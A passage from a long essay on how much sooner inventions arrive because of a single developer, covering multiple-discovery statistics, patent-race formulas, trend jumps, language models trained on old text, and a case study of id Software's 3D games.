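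- **Descriptions.** Somebody else set out a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld patented a device like the transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs applied for its own patent, but probably never built one. The materials of the time were not good enough.
- **Serious attempts.** Somebody else tried to make the invention by a workable method and failed. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to produce ammonia using high pressure and a metal catalyst before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded with the same approach.
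- **Successes and near-successes.** Somebody else got it to work, or came close. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine.

Potter found parallel work of some kind for 105 of the 190 inventions (55 per cent). For 72 of the 190 (38 per cent), the parallel work succeeded or nearly succeeded. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries who did not know of each other. The shares varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions. Potter found no clear change over time, though parallel successes may have become somewhat rarer in the twentieth century.

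The 38 per cent figure is the better measure of replaceability. Without the team at Bell Labs, Lilienfeld's patent would not have given anyone a working transistor. But a failed attempt shows that somebody was trying, and Ostwald or a successor might have succeeded later.

Potter tried to leave out copying. For example, he excluded Thomas Hancock's process for hardening rubber because Hancock had examined a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber before he began. In doubtful cases he generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent, and he did not exclude inventors merely because they might have heard of a rival. That may make his figure too high. But he could not count people who gave up when they heard someone else had succeeded and who would otherwise have succeeded themselves, which makes it too low.

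Potter's percentages are far higher than the 2 to 3 per cent in the academic surveys, but they cover a longer period. The surveys cover the length of one project, while Potter set no limit on how many years could separate two inventors. People had described steam turbines for hundreds of years before Charles Parsons built his in 1884. Even at 2 to 3 per cent a year, somebody would rediscover 33 to 46 per cent of abandoned ideas within 20 years. The importance of Potter's inventions probably explains much of the difference, as he suspects, but the longer period must explain some of it.

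Clancy and Potter both expect an idea to have many would-be discoverers if people can see in advance that it will matter. They disagree about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Clancy thinks progress is most fragile here, because few people are looking and it may be a long time before anyone replaces the one who gives up. Potter replies that his list includes such inventions, among them electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiple discovery. He admits that this is weak evidence, since he did not separate them from the rest. A more serious problem is that the list leaves out inventions nobody made, and those with several inventors had more chances to be included. Bitcoin, which very few people thought worth pursuing, fits Clancy's description well.

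### Scientists who could not read each other's work

Clancy reviews two cases in which war or politics cut scientists off from each other for years. Such isolation removes the main obstacle to observing rediscovery.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists from the two sides largely stopped meeting at conferences until well after it ended. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. To measure how similar the two sides' topics were, they translated paper titles into English and used software to compare each title with the five most similar from its own side and the five most similar from the other side. Before 1914, an American paper on electricity would have been about as close to the nearest German papers as to the nearest American ones. The gap between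 the two sides' topics then widened every year until the war ended, after which it stopped growing but did not fully close.

The two sides' topics diverged sooner than we would expect if the state of knowledge determined what scientists did next. But scientists were not only isolated from the other side. Their governments also set them to work on the war, and a blockaded country needs different chemistry from one that can still import nitrates and rubber. Titles also show only what people were studying, and two groups that study different topics for four years can still reach the same results within twenty years.

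American and Soviet mathematicians worked partly in isolation from each other for decades. George Borjas and Kirk Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov, who did major work on probability from the 1930s, built a school in Moscow. His student Vladimir Arnold solved one of the problems David Hilbert posed in 1900 and founded symplectic topology, a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than you would expect from their numbers. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with the Soviet Union opened up, he learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

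Stories like this one overstate the divergence, because people remember the problems that only the other side had solved and rarely mention the ones both sides had solved. Borjas and Doran did find that Americans cited Soviet papers much more once the isolation ended, but the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. Perhaps the most important results had crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or both sides had found them independently. To find out, Clancy proposes taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and checking how many had an American equivalent.

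### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have begun to train language models only on text from before a chosen date, to see whether the models reach ideas that people had later. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training one on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis meant this as a test of general AI, but it could also test whether the discovery was inevitable. If a model repeatedly reached general relativity from the literature up to 1911, that would be good evidence that other physicists could have done so.

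Attempts to have AI models rediscover later physics from old texts have mostly failed so far. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), summarises a report on them in Nature. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of physical effects that scientists of the time could observe, along with the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. When Hla asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. But the model did not develop the idea, and most of its other answers imitated the language of old physics without making sense of the effects.

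An isolated correct statement is weak evidence of a discovery. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a very small model that produced statements about a moving Earth both before and after further training on Earth-centred astronomy. The paper concludes that this did not show the model reasoning its way to a Sun-centred system.

The failures may also have more to do with the models than with the state of physics in 1900. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a larger model on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. They suggest testing it on later inventions such as the helicopter and the photocopier, but report no results. Much of the old text is badly scanned, and their models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models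 trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Given examples of computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, their models could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. A model this weak could miss relativity even if several physicists were close to it.

Tom Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can find patterns in data and derive consequences from premises, but are structurally incapable of producing new premises when there is little data. If so, a model's failure to find relativity would not be evidence of how close other physicists were to finding it. AI has since contributed to major results in mathematics, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but Zahavy could class these as deductions from existing premises. In any case, the models behind these results learned from modern text, so nobody can use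 them to test whether a model could find relativity from what physicists knew in 1911.

Successes would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge leaks into the training text. A library may record the wrong date for a modern book, or an old book may have a new introduction. Levine and colleagues found that their model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests a leak. This works for well-known events, but a modern editor's footnote could reveal a later idea in physics without mentioning any of those events.

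AI does better when researchers specify what it should look for. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained modern models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity. They counted a discovery only when a model exactly matched an answer scientists had published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The models made some discoveries, and more when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

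Their theory also implies that a model that makes discoveries must produce false statements. If each plausible new idea has an even chance of being true, the model will produce about one falsehood for every discovery. Tests of a historical model therefore need to count its wrong answers as well as its right ones, because a model that guesses often enough will eventually produce something that resembles relativity, and only a reader who already knows relativity will be able to pick it out.

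## How to calculate the time one developer gains

Nobody can rerun history without one developer, so any estimate of how much sooner an invention arrived because of them has to start from something we can observe or reasonably guess. Three starting points are the number of rivals, the speed of the developer's program, and how far the invention was above an existing trend. Each gives a formula with a definite answer, but the formulas measure different things, and their answers for the same invention can differ by a factor of a hundred.

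### Counting rivals

Suppose N developers are working on the same invention without influencing each other, and each has the same constant arrival rate, r. With a rate of 0.1 a year, a developer working alone would need ten years on average. The rates of independent developers add up, so the whole field has a rate of N × r and the first success comes after 1/(N × r) years on average. Without one of the developers it comes after 1/((N − 1) × r) years. The difference is the average date shift:

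1/((N − 1) × r) − 1/(N × r) = 1/(N × (N − 1) × r)

If each developer alone would need ten years, the formula gives these results:

| Developers | Average wait for the first success | Each developer's chance of winning | Average gap between the winner and the next | Average date shift from removing one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 50% | 10 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 33% | 5 years | 20 months |
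| 5 | 2 years | 20% | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 10 | 1 year | 10% | 13 months | 6 weeks |

The last two columns differ in whether the winner is known. Someone deciding whether to join four other developers doesn't know who will win, and should expect to bring the invention forward by six months. A historian who knows that this developer won should say 2.5 years, because the other four would still have needed that long on average. The two figures are consistent because somebody else wins in four cases out of five, and the developer's absence would then have changed nothing. In the fifth case it would have delayed the invention by an average of 2.5 years, and one fifth of 2.5 years is six months.

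The same reasoning works when developers are unequal. If one developer has a rate of a and all the others together have a rate of b, the average shift is the developer's chance of winning, a/(a + b), multiplied by the average gap after a win, 1/b. For example, if a field should succeed in two years on average and one company supplies half of the total rate, the field would need four years on average without that company. The average shift is therefore two years, and the average gain when the company wins is four years.

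These averages cover widely varying outcomes. With five developers, the winner is less than three months ahead about 10 per cent of the time and more than five years ahead about 14 per cent of the time. A single gap from history is therefore poor evidence of the average. If we see a gap of one year, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about three months to nearly 40 years. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone on 14 February 1876. That is good evidence that Gray was close behind, but it doesn't show how much later the telephone would have been invented if both had worked on something else.

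The rates are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can observe them directly. Clancy used 2 to 3 per cent a year for ordinary academic ideas, which implies an average gap of 33 to 50 years. His illustrative rate of 10 per cent for important ideas implies a gap of ten years.

Economists developed this model to study patent races, in which the first firm to finish takes the whole prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury used it to study how much competition is best for research. In his version, each firm pays for its research at the start and finishes at a random date, and spending more raises its arrival rate. When more firms enter, each has a smaller chance of winning and spends less. The invention still comes sooner, because the new firms add more to the total rate than the existing firms remove by cutting their spending.

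Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) reformulated *Market Structure and Innovation* by changing how the firms pay. In their version, firms spend continuously until one wins, and each firm spends more when it has more rivals. A firm with no rivals can work slowly because the prize will still be there next year.

The choice between these versions matters because even a modest reaction by rivals can halve the date shift or increase it by half. In the example with five developers, removing one delays the invention by six months if the other four carry on as before. If each of the four raises its rate by a tenth, as in Loury's version, the delay falls to about three months. If each slows down by a tenth, as Lee and Wilde would expect, it rises to about nine.

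The shift could even be zero. Sah and Stiglitz (1987), in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, let each firm run several research projects at once, and found conditions under which the total amount of research does not depend on the number of firms. Under these conditions, if one firm disappears, the others do more research to make up for it. Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the Invariance of Market Innovation*, disputes that these conditions are common. They seem unlikely where few people have the necessary skills, since a company can't start a second project without somebody to run it.

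A deeper problem is that a constant rate ignores what developers learn as they work. In such a model, a team that has worked for nine years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that started this morning. Doraszelski (2003) explains that these models cannot represent accumulated knowledge. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues add in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest isn't really a race, since no firm can pull ahead.

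Suppose that experience raises a firm's rate of discovery and that one firm starts slightly before another. If the prize is big enough to support only one research programme, and the second firm cannot overtake the first in experience, the second firm gives up at once, however small the head start. Its chance of winning may have been almost as good, but both firms can see that it would be the first to find that continuing was no longer worthwhile.

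A firm may have no rivals because nobody else was interested, or because the others could see who was going to win and gave up. In the second case, counting rivals could wrongly suggest that the invention depended entirely on the first firm. Without that firm, a second would have stayed in and done the same work. If the second firm would have started a month later, the first brought the invention forward by one month on average.

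### Turning speed into years

We can calculate the time gained more directly for software. A program that runs k times faster than the obvious version can match that version's speed on a machine k times slower. If machines double in speed every D years, the slower machine was available D × log₂(k) years earlier, where log₂(k) is the number of doublings in a k-fold speedup.

Carmack said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he spent much of his first couple of decades of programming on things everybody already knew they wanted, but that had to happen "2 to 10 times faster" than the straightforward way allowed. A twofold gain equals one doubling of computer speed, and a tenfold gain equals about 3.3 doublings. If speeds double every 18 to 24 months, his techniques saved 1.5 to 6.6 years of waiting for faster computers, and the fivefold gain from his scrolling method saved 3.5 to 4.6 years.

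People often take a doubling time of about two years from Moore's law, which strictly describes the number of transistors on a chip. Processor speed has not kept to that rate. Intel's main line of processors became about 100 times faster every ten years for more than two decades, which is a doubling every 18 months. Between 2015 and 2018, processors improved by only about 4 per cent a year, a rate at which doubling takes nearly 18 years. In those years, a program twice as fast as its rivals was ahead by far more time than in 1990, unless the rivals could move their work to graphics chips, which were still improving quickly.

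Waiting for better hardware can also be a sensible plan. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* calculates when a scientist should put off buying a computer. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a job that would take more than about 26 months on today's machine will finish sooner if the scientist waits for a faster one. Some of an early mover's rivals may be waiting for this reason, ready to start once the hardware improves.

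As with Carmack's scrolling on the PC, the wait for better hardware is only an upper bound on the time gained, since a rival may find a trick before the hardware arrives. His earliest scrolling trick, on an Apple II, shows that finding one doesn't require an expert. The machine was too slow to redraw a whole screen of graphics from a BASIC program, but it could scroll text, and it handled text and coarse graphics in almost the same way. He switched it to graphics and sent the command for a new line of text, and the picture moved up. He says he barely understood the settings he was changing, and he didn't yet know how to write the fast routine that did the scrolling.

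Better hardware also makes the trick easier to find. A game that needs a tenfold speed-up today will need only a fivefold one after hardware speed doubles, and a 2.5-fold one after it doubles again. Far more programmers can achieve a 2.5-fold speed-up than a tenfold one. More people probably try, too, once the product looks nearly possible.

Suppose the obvious method will work in five years, and until then other programmers find tricks of their own at a constant arrival rate of 0.25 a year. The average wait until either happens is (1 − e^(−0.25 × 5))/0.25, or just under three years. If the rate starts at 0.25 but rises as the hardware improves, the average wait is shorter.

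The bound holds only if somebody would make the product once the obvious method worked. That assumption is reasonable for smooth scrolling, which game programmers already wanted, but it would have been wrong for Bitcoin, which ordinary computers could have run years before anybody built it. The bound also requires k to be calculated against what rivals would really have written. Carmack mentions that a badly chosen loop in Python can run up to a million times slower than the same operation on a graphics chip. That is 20 doublings, or 30 to 40 years, but a developer who avoids such a loop doesn't gain that much time, because rivals would avoid it too.

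### Measuring the jump above a trend

When a technology has been improving steadily, we can calculate how much longer the old trend would have taken to reach a new level. We subtract the value the trend predicted from the new value, then divide by the trend's yearly progress. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, extended until 2020) gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, so we would expect 610 now. If a new machine reaches 800, it is 190 units above the trend, which is 95 years of progress.

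AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books, to see how often technologies jump ahead of their past rate of progress. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained a jump of at least a hundred years. Many of these jumps were in trends too noisy or sparse to predict the next point. The researchers judged that ten events had clearly produced more than a century of progress at once.

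| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
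| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| R-7 intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

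The list exaggerates how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain them. The two AI trends in the study were smoother. The best chess programs never jumped by ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years long.

The last column of the table measures the size of each jump against the earlier trend, not how much sooner a developer made it happen. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suspects that the businessman Cyrus Field brought the transatlantic telegraph forward by years. He led all five attempts to lay a cable, put in his own money and kept raising more after the early failures. But his persistence hardly affected the size of the jump. Before the cable, news took more than a week to cross the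 ocean by ship, so the first cable would have been enormously faster no matter who laid it or when. The figure of 2,085 years is so large because it extrapolates the trend in ship speeds, and the telegraph was a different technology.

The transatlantic flight is a similar case. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster and flying further since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown made the flight in 1919, sixteen years of improvement showed up in the record at once. They were competing with several other crews for a newspaper's prize, so they may have crossed only weeks or months before someone else would have.

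The answer also depends heavily on which curve we draw through the earlier points. Explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength in a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. If we treat that progress as exponential, strength doubled every 500 years, and the bomb was about 5,600 years early. (AI Impacts gets 7,000 years from fuller data.) If we treat it as a straight line, the bomb was about three million years early.

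The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if their growth was accelerating, as warships' growth had been. By many measures, nobody built a bigger ship for another forty years. Forty years is probably the best of these estimates, though it has its own bias, since later shipbuilders knew the *Great Eastern* had lost money.

A jump may also begin a period of faster progress that somebody else would soon have started. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ raised it by about 60 degrees, and it rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Sixty degrees is about 140 years of progress at the old pace, but only about ten at the new one. Even ten years may overstate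 the gain, because laboratories were already testing similar materials after a surprising discovery the year before.

A small jump is also weak evidence that a developer didn't matter. AI Impacts (2019) does not count a jump when a field stands still for a century and then makes all of the expected progress at once. By this measure, an inventor who restarts a stalled field gains no time, even if the field would otherwise have stayed stalled for another fifty years. A smooth trend may also depend on a few people who keep making the next improvement.

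### When rivals and costs change together

Developers learn from each other long before anyone finishes, but most of these estimates treat the rivals as independent of the early mover. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, Choi (1991) considers firms that don't know how hard their task is. When a rival completes an early stage, a firm is less likely to win, but it also learns that the task may be easier than it feared. Without the early mover, the others would lose this encouragement, so they might work more slowly or stop.

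If we don't know how hard a problem was, the time to the first success is also evidence of its difficulty. Suppose five developers are working on a problem that is equally likely to be easy, so that each alone would need five years on average, or hard, so that each would need fifty. If one of them succeeds after a year, the problem is probably easy, and the average gap to the next developer is about 3.5 years. If the first success takes five years, the problem is probably hard, and the average gap is more than 11 years. A late success then suggests a larger date shift. But if the rivals had been gaining experience all that time and were nearly finished, we would expect a smaller one. Which effect is stronger depends on the field, but *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) gives a reason to take the possibility of a larger shift seriously. In its model, firms become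 more pessimistic as time passes without success, cut their spending and may leave, so the eventual winner could be one of the few still trying.

Falling costs usually make it less likely that one developer gains much time. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design (2020)* lists spreadsheets in the late 1970s and email in the 1980s among the things that exponential progress made feasible, first technically and then economically. It advises, "If you catch one of these moments you can be a hero", but others can often see the same opportunity, so their arrival rates rise too.

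If every developer's rate doubles whenever computing power doubles, a developer who supplies a share s of the field's total rate brings the invention forward by at most log₂(1/(1 − s)) doublings on average. For example, if one of two equal developers is removed, the other will match their current combined rate after one doubling, so the average delay can't exceed one doubling time. If computing power doubles every two years, that is at most two years, whereas the formula with constant rates gave five.

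According to the race formula, a thousand developers who would each need ten years alone should succeed in less than four days. But experiments take time, as does waiting for other people to produce the parts, and extra developers can't remove all of that time. The prerequisite date also limits how much time one developer can gain. If the last necessary part becomes affordable in January and somebody else would otherwise finish the invention in September, the developer can gain eight months at most, even by starting work ten years earlier.

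## Real-time 3D games on the home computer, 1973 to 1996

First-person 3D games are older than the home computer. By the early 1970s, players were shooting at each other in line-drawn mazes. People with more expensive machines were also ahead of PC game makers at almost every later step, from solid walls to realistic surfaces. id Software may still have changed when ordinary people could play such games, and we know enough about its dates and rivals to attempt an estimate of how much.

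In a real-time 3D game, the computer redraws the scene from the player's new position many times a second. These were the main steps:

| Date | Game or machine | Where people played it | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | *Maze War* | Research computers at NASA | Line-drawn corridors and human opponents |
| 1974 | *Spasim* | PLATO, a university computer network | Line-drawn spaceships and up to 32 players |
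| 1979 | subLOGIC's *Flight Simulator* | Apple II | A line-drawn landscape on a home computer |
| 1980 | *Battlezone* | Arcades | Line-drawn tanks and free turning |
| 1987 | *MIDI Maze* | Atari ST | Plain coloured walls and up to 16 linked computers |
| 1989 | *Hard Drivin'* | Arcades | Driving among solid coloured shapes |
| April 1991 | *Hovertank 3D* (id) | PC | Plain coloured walls and fast movement |
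| November 1991 | *Catacomb 3-D* (id) | PC | Textured walls in 16 colours |
| March 1992 | *Ultima Underworld* | PC | Textured walls, floors and ceilings, with slopes and jumping |
| May 1992 | *Wolfenstein 3D* (id) | PC | Textured walls in 256 colours at high speed |
| 1993 | *Star Fox* | Super Nintendo | Solid 3D shapes, with an extra chip in the cartridge |
| 1993 | *Ridge Racer* | Arcades | Fast driving with textured surfaces |
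| December 1993 | *Doom* (id) | PC | Walls at any angle, varying heights and network play |
| December 1994 | Sony PlayStation | Homes in Japan | A console with hardware for textured 3D |
| Early 1995 | *Descent* | PC | Flight in any direction through textured tunnels |
| June 1996 | *Quake* (id) | PC | Full 3D rooms and monsters |

The earliest date, 1973 for *Maze War*, is the least certain. Its creators gave that date from memory, and histories that give 1974 are usually referring to the version developed at MIT after one of the creators took the game there.

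The table leaves out many attempts. Paul Neurath, who later led the making of *Ultima Underworld*, recalls building a 3D space game out of text characters with a friend at university in 1978, according to Jimmy Maher's *Life Off the Grid, Part 1* (2019). So many people arrived at the idea that it would be hard to argue that 3D games depended on anyone in particular. It is even harder given that the PlayStation brought textured 3D into homes three years after *Catacomb 3-D*, with little sign that Sony needed id's example. It remains unclear whether, without id, PC owners would have had textured 3D much before the PlayStation, and what kind of games they would have played.

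### Why 3D was hard on a PC of 1991

A console like the Super Nintendo had chips for moving small ready-made pictures around the screen. These suited a Mario game but were little help in drawing a corridor from any angle. IBM had designed the PC for office work, as the programmer Fabien Sanglard explains in his book on the *Wolfenstein 3D* engine, and it had no such chips. But it had a much faster processor, and programs could set each pixel in its screen memory directly.

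Even so, there was very little time for each pixel. A full screen had 320 × 200, or 64,000, pixels, so thirty frames a second meant drawing 1.92 million pixels a second. A 386 processor at 33 MHz, which was fast for 1991, carried out about eight million instructions a second, or roughly four per pixel, and it had to use some of those for the monsters, sound and controls.

The 386 also lacked circuits for calculating with fractions, which 3D geometry uses constantly. Programmers got round this with fixed-point arithmetic. They stored distances as whole numbers of a small unit, such as a 65,536th of a block, so that the processor could add them as integers.

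The simplest way to save work was to give each wall a single colour, as in *Hovertank 3D*, because the processor can fill a long run of pixels with one colour very quickly. But plain grey dungeon walls look poor, and designers wanted them to look like stone and moss. Texture mapping does this by covering each wall with a picture.

Perspective makes the picture on a wall slow to draw. Its details shrink with distance, so in general the program has to divide by the distance at every pixel to find which part of the picture belongs there. A division took 27 clock cycles on the 386, compared with two for an addition. At 1.92 million pixels a second, the divisions alone would need 52 million cycles a second, but the processor ran at only 33 million.

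Chris Green, who wrote the texture mapper for *Ultima Underworld*, avoided most of the divisions by accepting some distortion. His program ignored differences in distance across each surface and stretched the picture over it as if the surface lay flat on the screen. This was fast, but walls seemed to bend when the player came close.

Carmack restricted the world instead. If all walls are vertical and the player cannot look up or down, every point in a vertical strip of wall is at the same depth in the scene. The program can then find the strip's height with one division and stretch the picture evenly to fit, without making the wall look bent. Drawing 320 strips at thirty frames a second takes 9,600 divisions a second, which use less than 1 per cent of the processor's time. In Handmade Hero's *History of Software Texture Mapping in Games* (2016), a recorded panel of veteran programmers, Chris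 Hecker contrasted Carmack's perfect solution to one specific problem with the more general approach of Neurath's studio.

The program also has to work out which walls the player can see. *Wolfenstein 3D* does this by ray casting. For each vertical strip of the screen, up to 320 per frame, it follows an imaginary line, or ray, from the player's eye until it hits a wall. Every level is a grid of 64 by 64 square blocks, so a wall can begin only where the ray crosses from one block into another. The program checks only those crossings, which is faster than checking at regular intervals and avoids the risk of missing a corner. Once it has found where the ray first crosses a north-south grid line and an east-west one, it can find each later crossing with two additions.

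Carmack told Sanglard that he chose ray casting because he could not get his earlier method to work reliably, though people often credit ray casting for the game's speed. The earlier method, used in *Catacomb 3-D*, drew whole stretches of wall at a time and left visible faults from some angles. Casting a separate ray for each strip of the screen was slower than a good version of that method would have been, but the code was short and "rock-solid". Carmack was 21 and had been programming in C for a year. A better-trained programmer might have written a faster game, which suggests that id's lead did not rest on skills nobody else had.

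Much of *Wolfenstein*'s speed came from what Carmack called compiled scalers. Each wall picture was 64 pixels high, and the game had to stretch or shrink it to anything from 2 to 512 pixels. An ordinary routine would work out which pixel of the picture to copy for every pixel on the screen. *Wolfenstein* instead writes a separate piece of machine code for each height when it starts, so it doesn't have to repeat this calculation during play. A full set of 255 routines would have taken about 178 kilobytes, and the game had to run within 640. Above a height of 76 pixels, id therefore made only every other routine, which reduced the set to 136 routines in 83 kilobytes but made nearby walls very slightly wrong.

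The game also drew neighbouring strips together when they showed the same column of the picture, as happens when the player stands close to a wall. The PC's display hardware could write up to four such strips in a single operation. Sanglard altered the program to colour in the strips that needed no write of their own, and in his test scenes drawing strips together avoided about half of the writes.

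For *Doom*, Carmack wanted walls at any angle and floors at different heights, so he could not keep the grid. He replaced it with binary space partitioning, which Henry Fuchs, Zvi Kedem and Bruce Naylor had published in 1980. Before the game ships, a program picks a wall and extends it into a line that cuts the map in two. It cuts each half the same way until every piece is a simple shape with no wall hiding another. During play, anything on the player's side of a cut must be nearer than anything beyond it. By checking one cut after another, the game gets the walls in order from near to far without sorting them, and it can stop as soon as it has filled the screen.

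This idea took thirteen years to get from the journal to *Doom*. Slow home computers explain only part of the delay, because the method saves work and so is most useful on slow machines. Carmack first used it in 1993 to get *Wolfenstein* running on the Super Nintendo, whose processor was less than a quarter as fast as the PC's.

Even with these savings, *Doom* was "fairly marginal in terms of speed", as Carmack later told the fan site Doomworld. On a 386 it ran at under ten frames a second until id added a mode that drew every strip twice as wide. The game also could not put one room above another. *Quake* removed that restriction. In an interview in the *John Carmack Archive* (2008), Carmack says he started each generation of engine, including the one for *Quake*, with an empty file.

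### What id knew about *Ultima Underworld*

*Catacomb 3-D* was released four months before *Ultima Underworld*. That gap is very short, but it doesn't separate two independent inventions, because the teams hadn't worked in isolation. Their accounts differ slightly on how much id knew about *Ultima Underworld*.

Green had begun experimenting with textures in the late 1980s, while working on *Flight Simulator*. It was commonly thought that home computers would need perhaps another decade to handle them. He moved to a company run by Neurath's friend Ned Lerner, where he got a compromise working on newer PCs. Neurath saw it and decided to build a dungeon game around it. In June 1990 Neurath's small team showed publishers a demo. Its programmer, Doug Church, told Pix's Origin Adventures that a player could walk around a set of textured walls, but there was no lighting, floor or ceiling.

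id's founders agree that they heard about this from Neurath. John Romero had worked with him at the publisher Origin, and rang to catch up. Neurath mentioned a new technique called texture mapping, and Romero asked what it was, as he recalls in Shacknews' *Living the Dream*. In his foreword to Sanglard's book, the designer Tom Hall remembers Romero passing this on, and Carmack looking up, thinking for a moment and saying, "I can do that." Hall and the artist Adrian Carmack (no relation) both place the call before *Hovertank 3D*, so it came by early 1991 at the latest.

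According to Neurath, id knew more than this, because Carmack and Romero saw the 1990 demo themselves and Carmack remarked that he could write a faster texture mapper.

Carmack himself describes the call as less important. At about 18 he had bought the standard textbook on computer graphics, by James Foley and Andries van Dam, which had many colour plates of textured scenes from million-dollar systems. He told Shacknews that *Hovertank* had plain walls partly for speed and partly because he had not yet solved the perspective, and that textures were "obviously the next thing".

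These stories are compatible, and in none of them does id copy any code. Carmack already had the idea and the geometry. Neurath supplied the news, by telephone or in person, that somebody had textures working in a PC game. That could still have mattered a good deal. John Miles, who programmed 3D games at Origin, spoke on the Handmade Hero panel about the inspiration he took from such proof that something could be done. id's textures therefore came partly through copying, and we can't treat the four months as the time between two independent inventions.

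Church is "100 per cent sure" that *Wolfenstein* did not inspire *Underworld*, which his team began well over a year earlier. Much of what the team used came from books and journals in the MIT library, dating from the 1970s and even the 1960s. The PCs of 1990 were about as powerful as the best research workstations of 1980, so the old papers suited them well.

This makes *Underworld* a good guide to what would have happened without id. The original plan was to release it for Christmas 1991, about a month after *Catacomb 3-D*. But it was lucky to be released at all. Neurath told Sam Machkovech (2022), in *Madden '93 and immersive sim origins*, that nearly every publisher turned the demo down, often saying there was no market for it. Origin paid an advance of only $30,000 and considered walking away about a year into the work. Neurath kept the project going by offering to pay most of the remaining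 costs himself, helped by income from an American football game. If he had been more cautious, historians would now find no close rival to id and might conclude that textured 3D on the PC had depended on Carmack.

### Whether older machines could have run these games

Slow hardware alone does not explain why *Wolfenstein 3D* wasn't made earlier, because its original code also works on older machines. id wrote the game for the 386, but it was also playable, at a lower frame rate, on PCs with the older 286 processor. IBM had sold a 286 machine since 1984, and in 1987 it introduced the 256-colour display that the game needs. A slow version was therefore technically possible about five years before id made the game.

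The Super Nintendo version supports the same conclusion. The console's processor ran about 1.8 million instructions a second, compared with eight million for the fast 386. Carmack's first attempt was too slow, so he switched to binary space partitioning and drew only 112 by 80 pixels, and the console doubled the image in size. id's team finished the conversion in about three weeks.

Hobbyists have since made such games run on much older computers. Carmack remembers the PC version running mostly "in the teens" of frames per second. The Amiga 500, a home computer from 1987, carried out about 1.3 million instructions a second, so a direct conversion might have managed two or three frames per second. The Amiga also spreads the colour of each pixel over several areas of memory, which makes thin vertical strips awkward to draw. Yet in the 2020s hobbyists built *Dread*, a playable game in the style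 of *Doom*, for the Amiga 500. Another hobbyist adapted *Wolfenstein* to the 8088, the processor of the first IBM PC in 1981. By the same arithmetic, a direct conversion would need more than a second per frame on that machine. The adapted version saves work by using far fewer colours, though it is still slow on the oldest models.

These later feats are weaker evidence than the 286. Their programmers had thirty years of published tricks, modern computers to develop on, and certainty that people enjoy this kind of game, none of which anyone had in 1987. The feats show that the machines could run such games, but not that anyone at the time was close to writing one.

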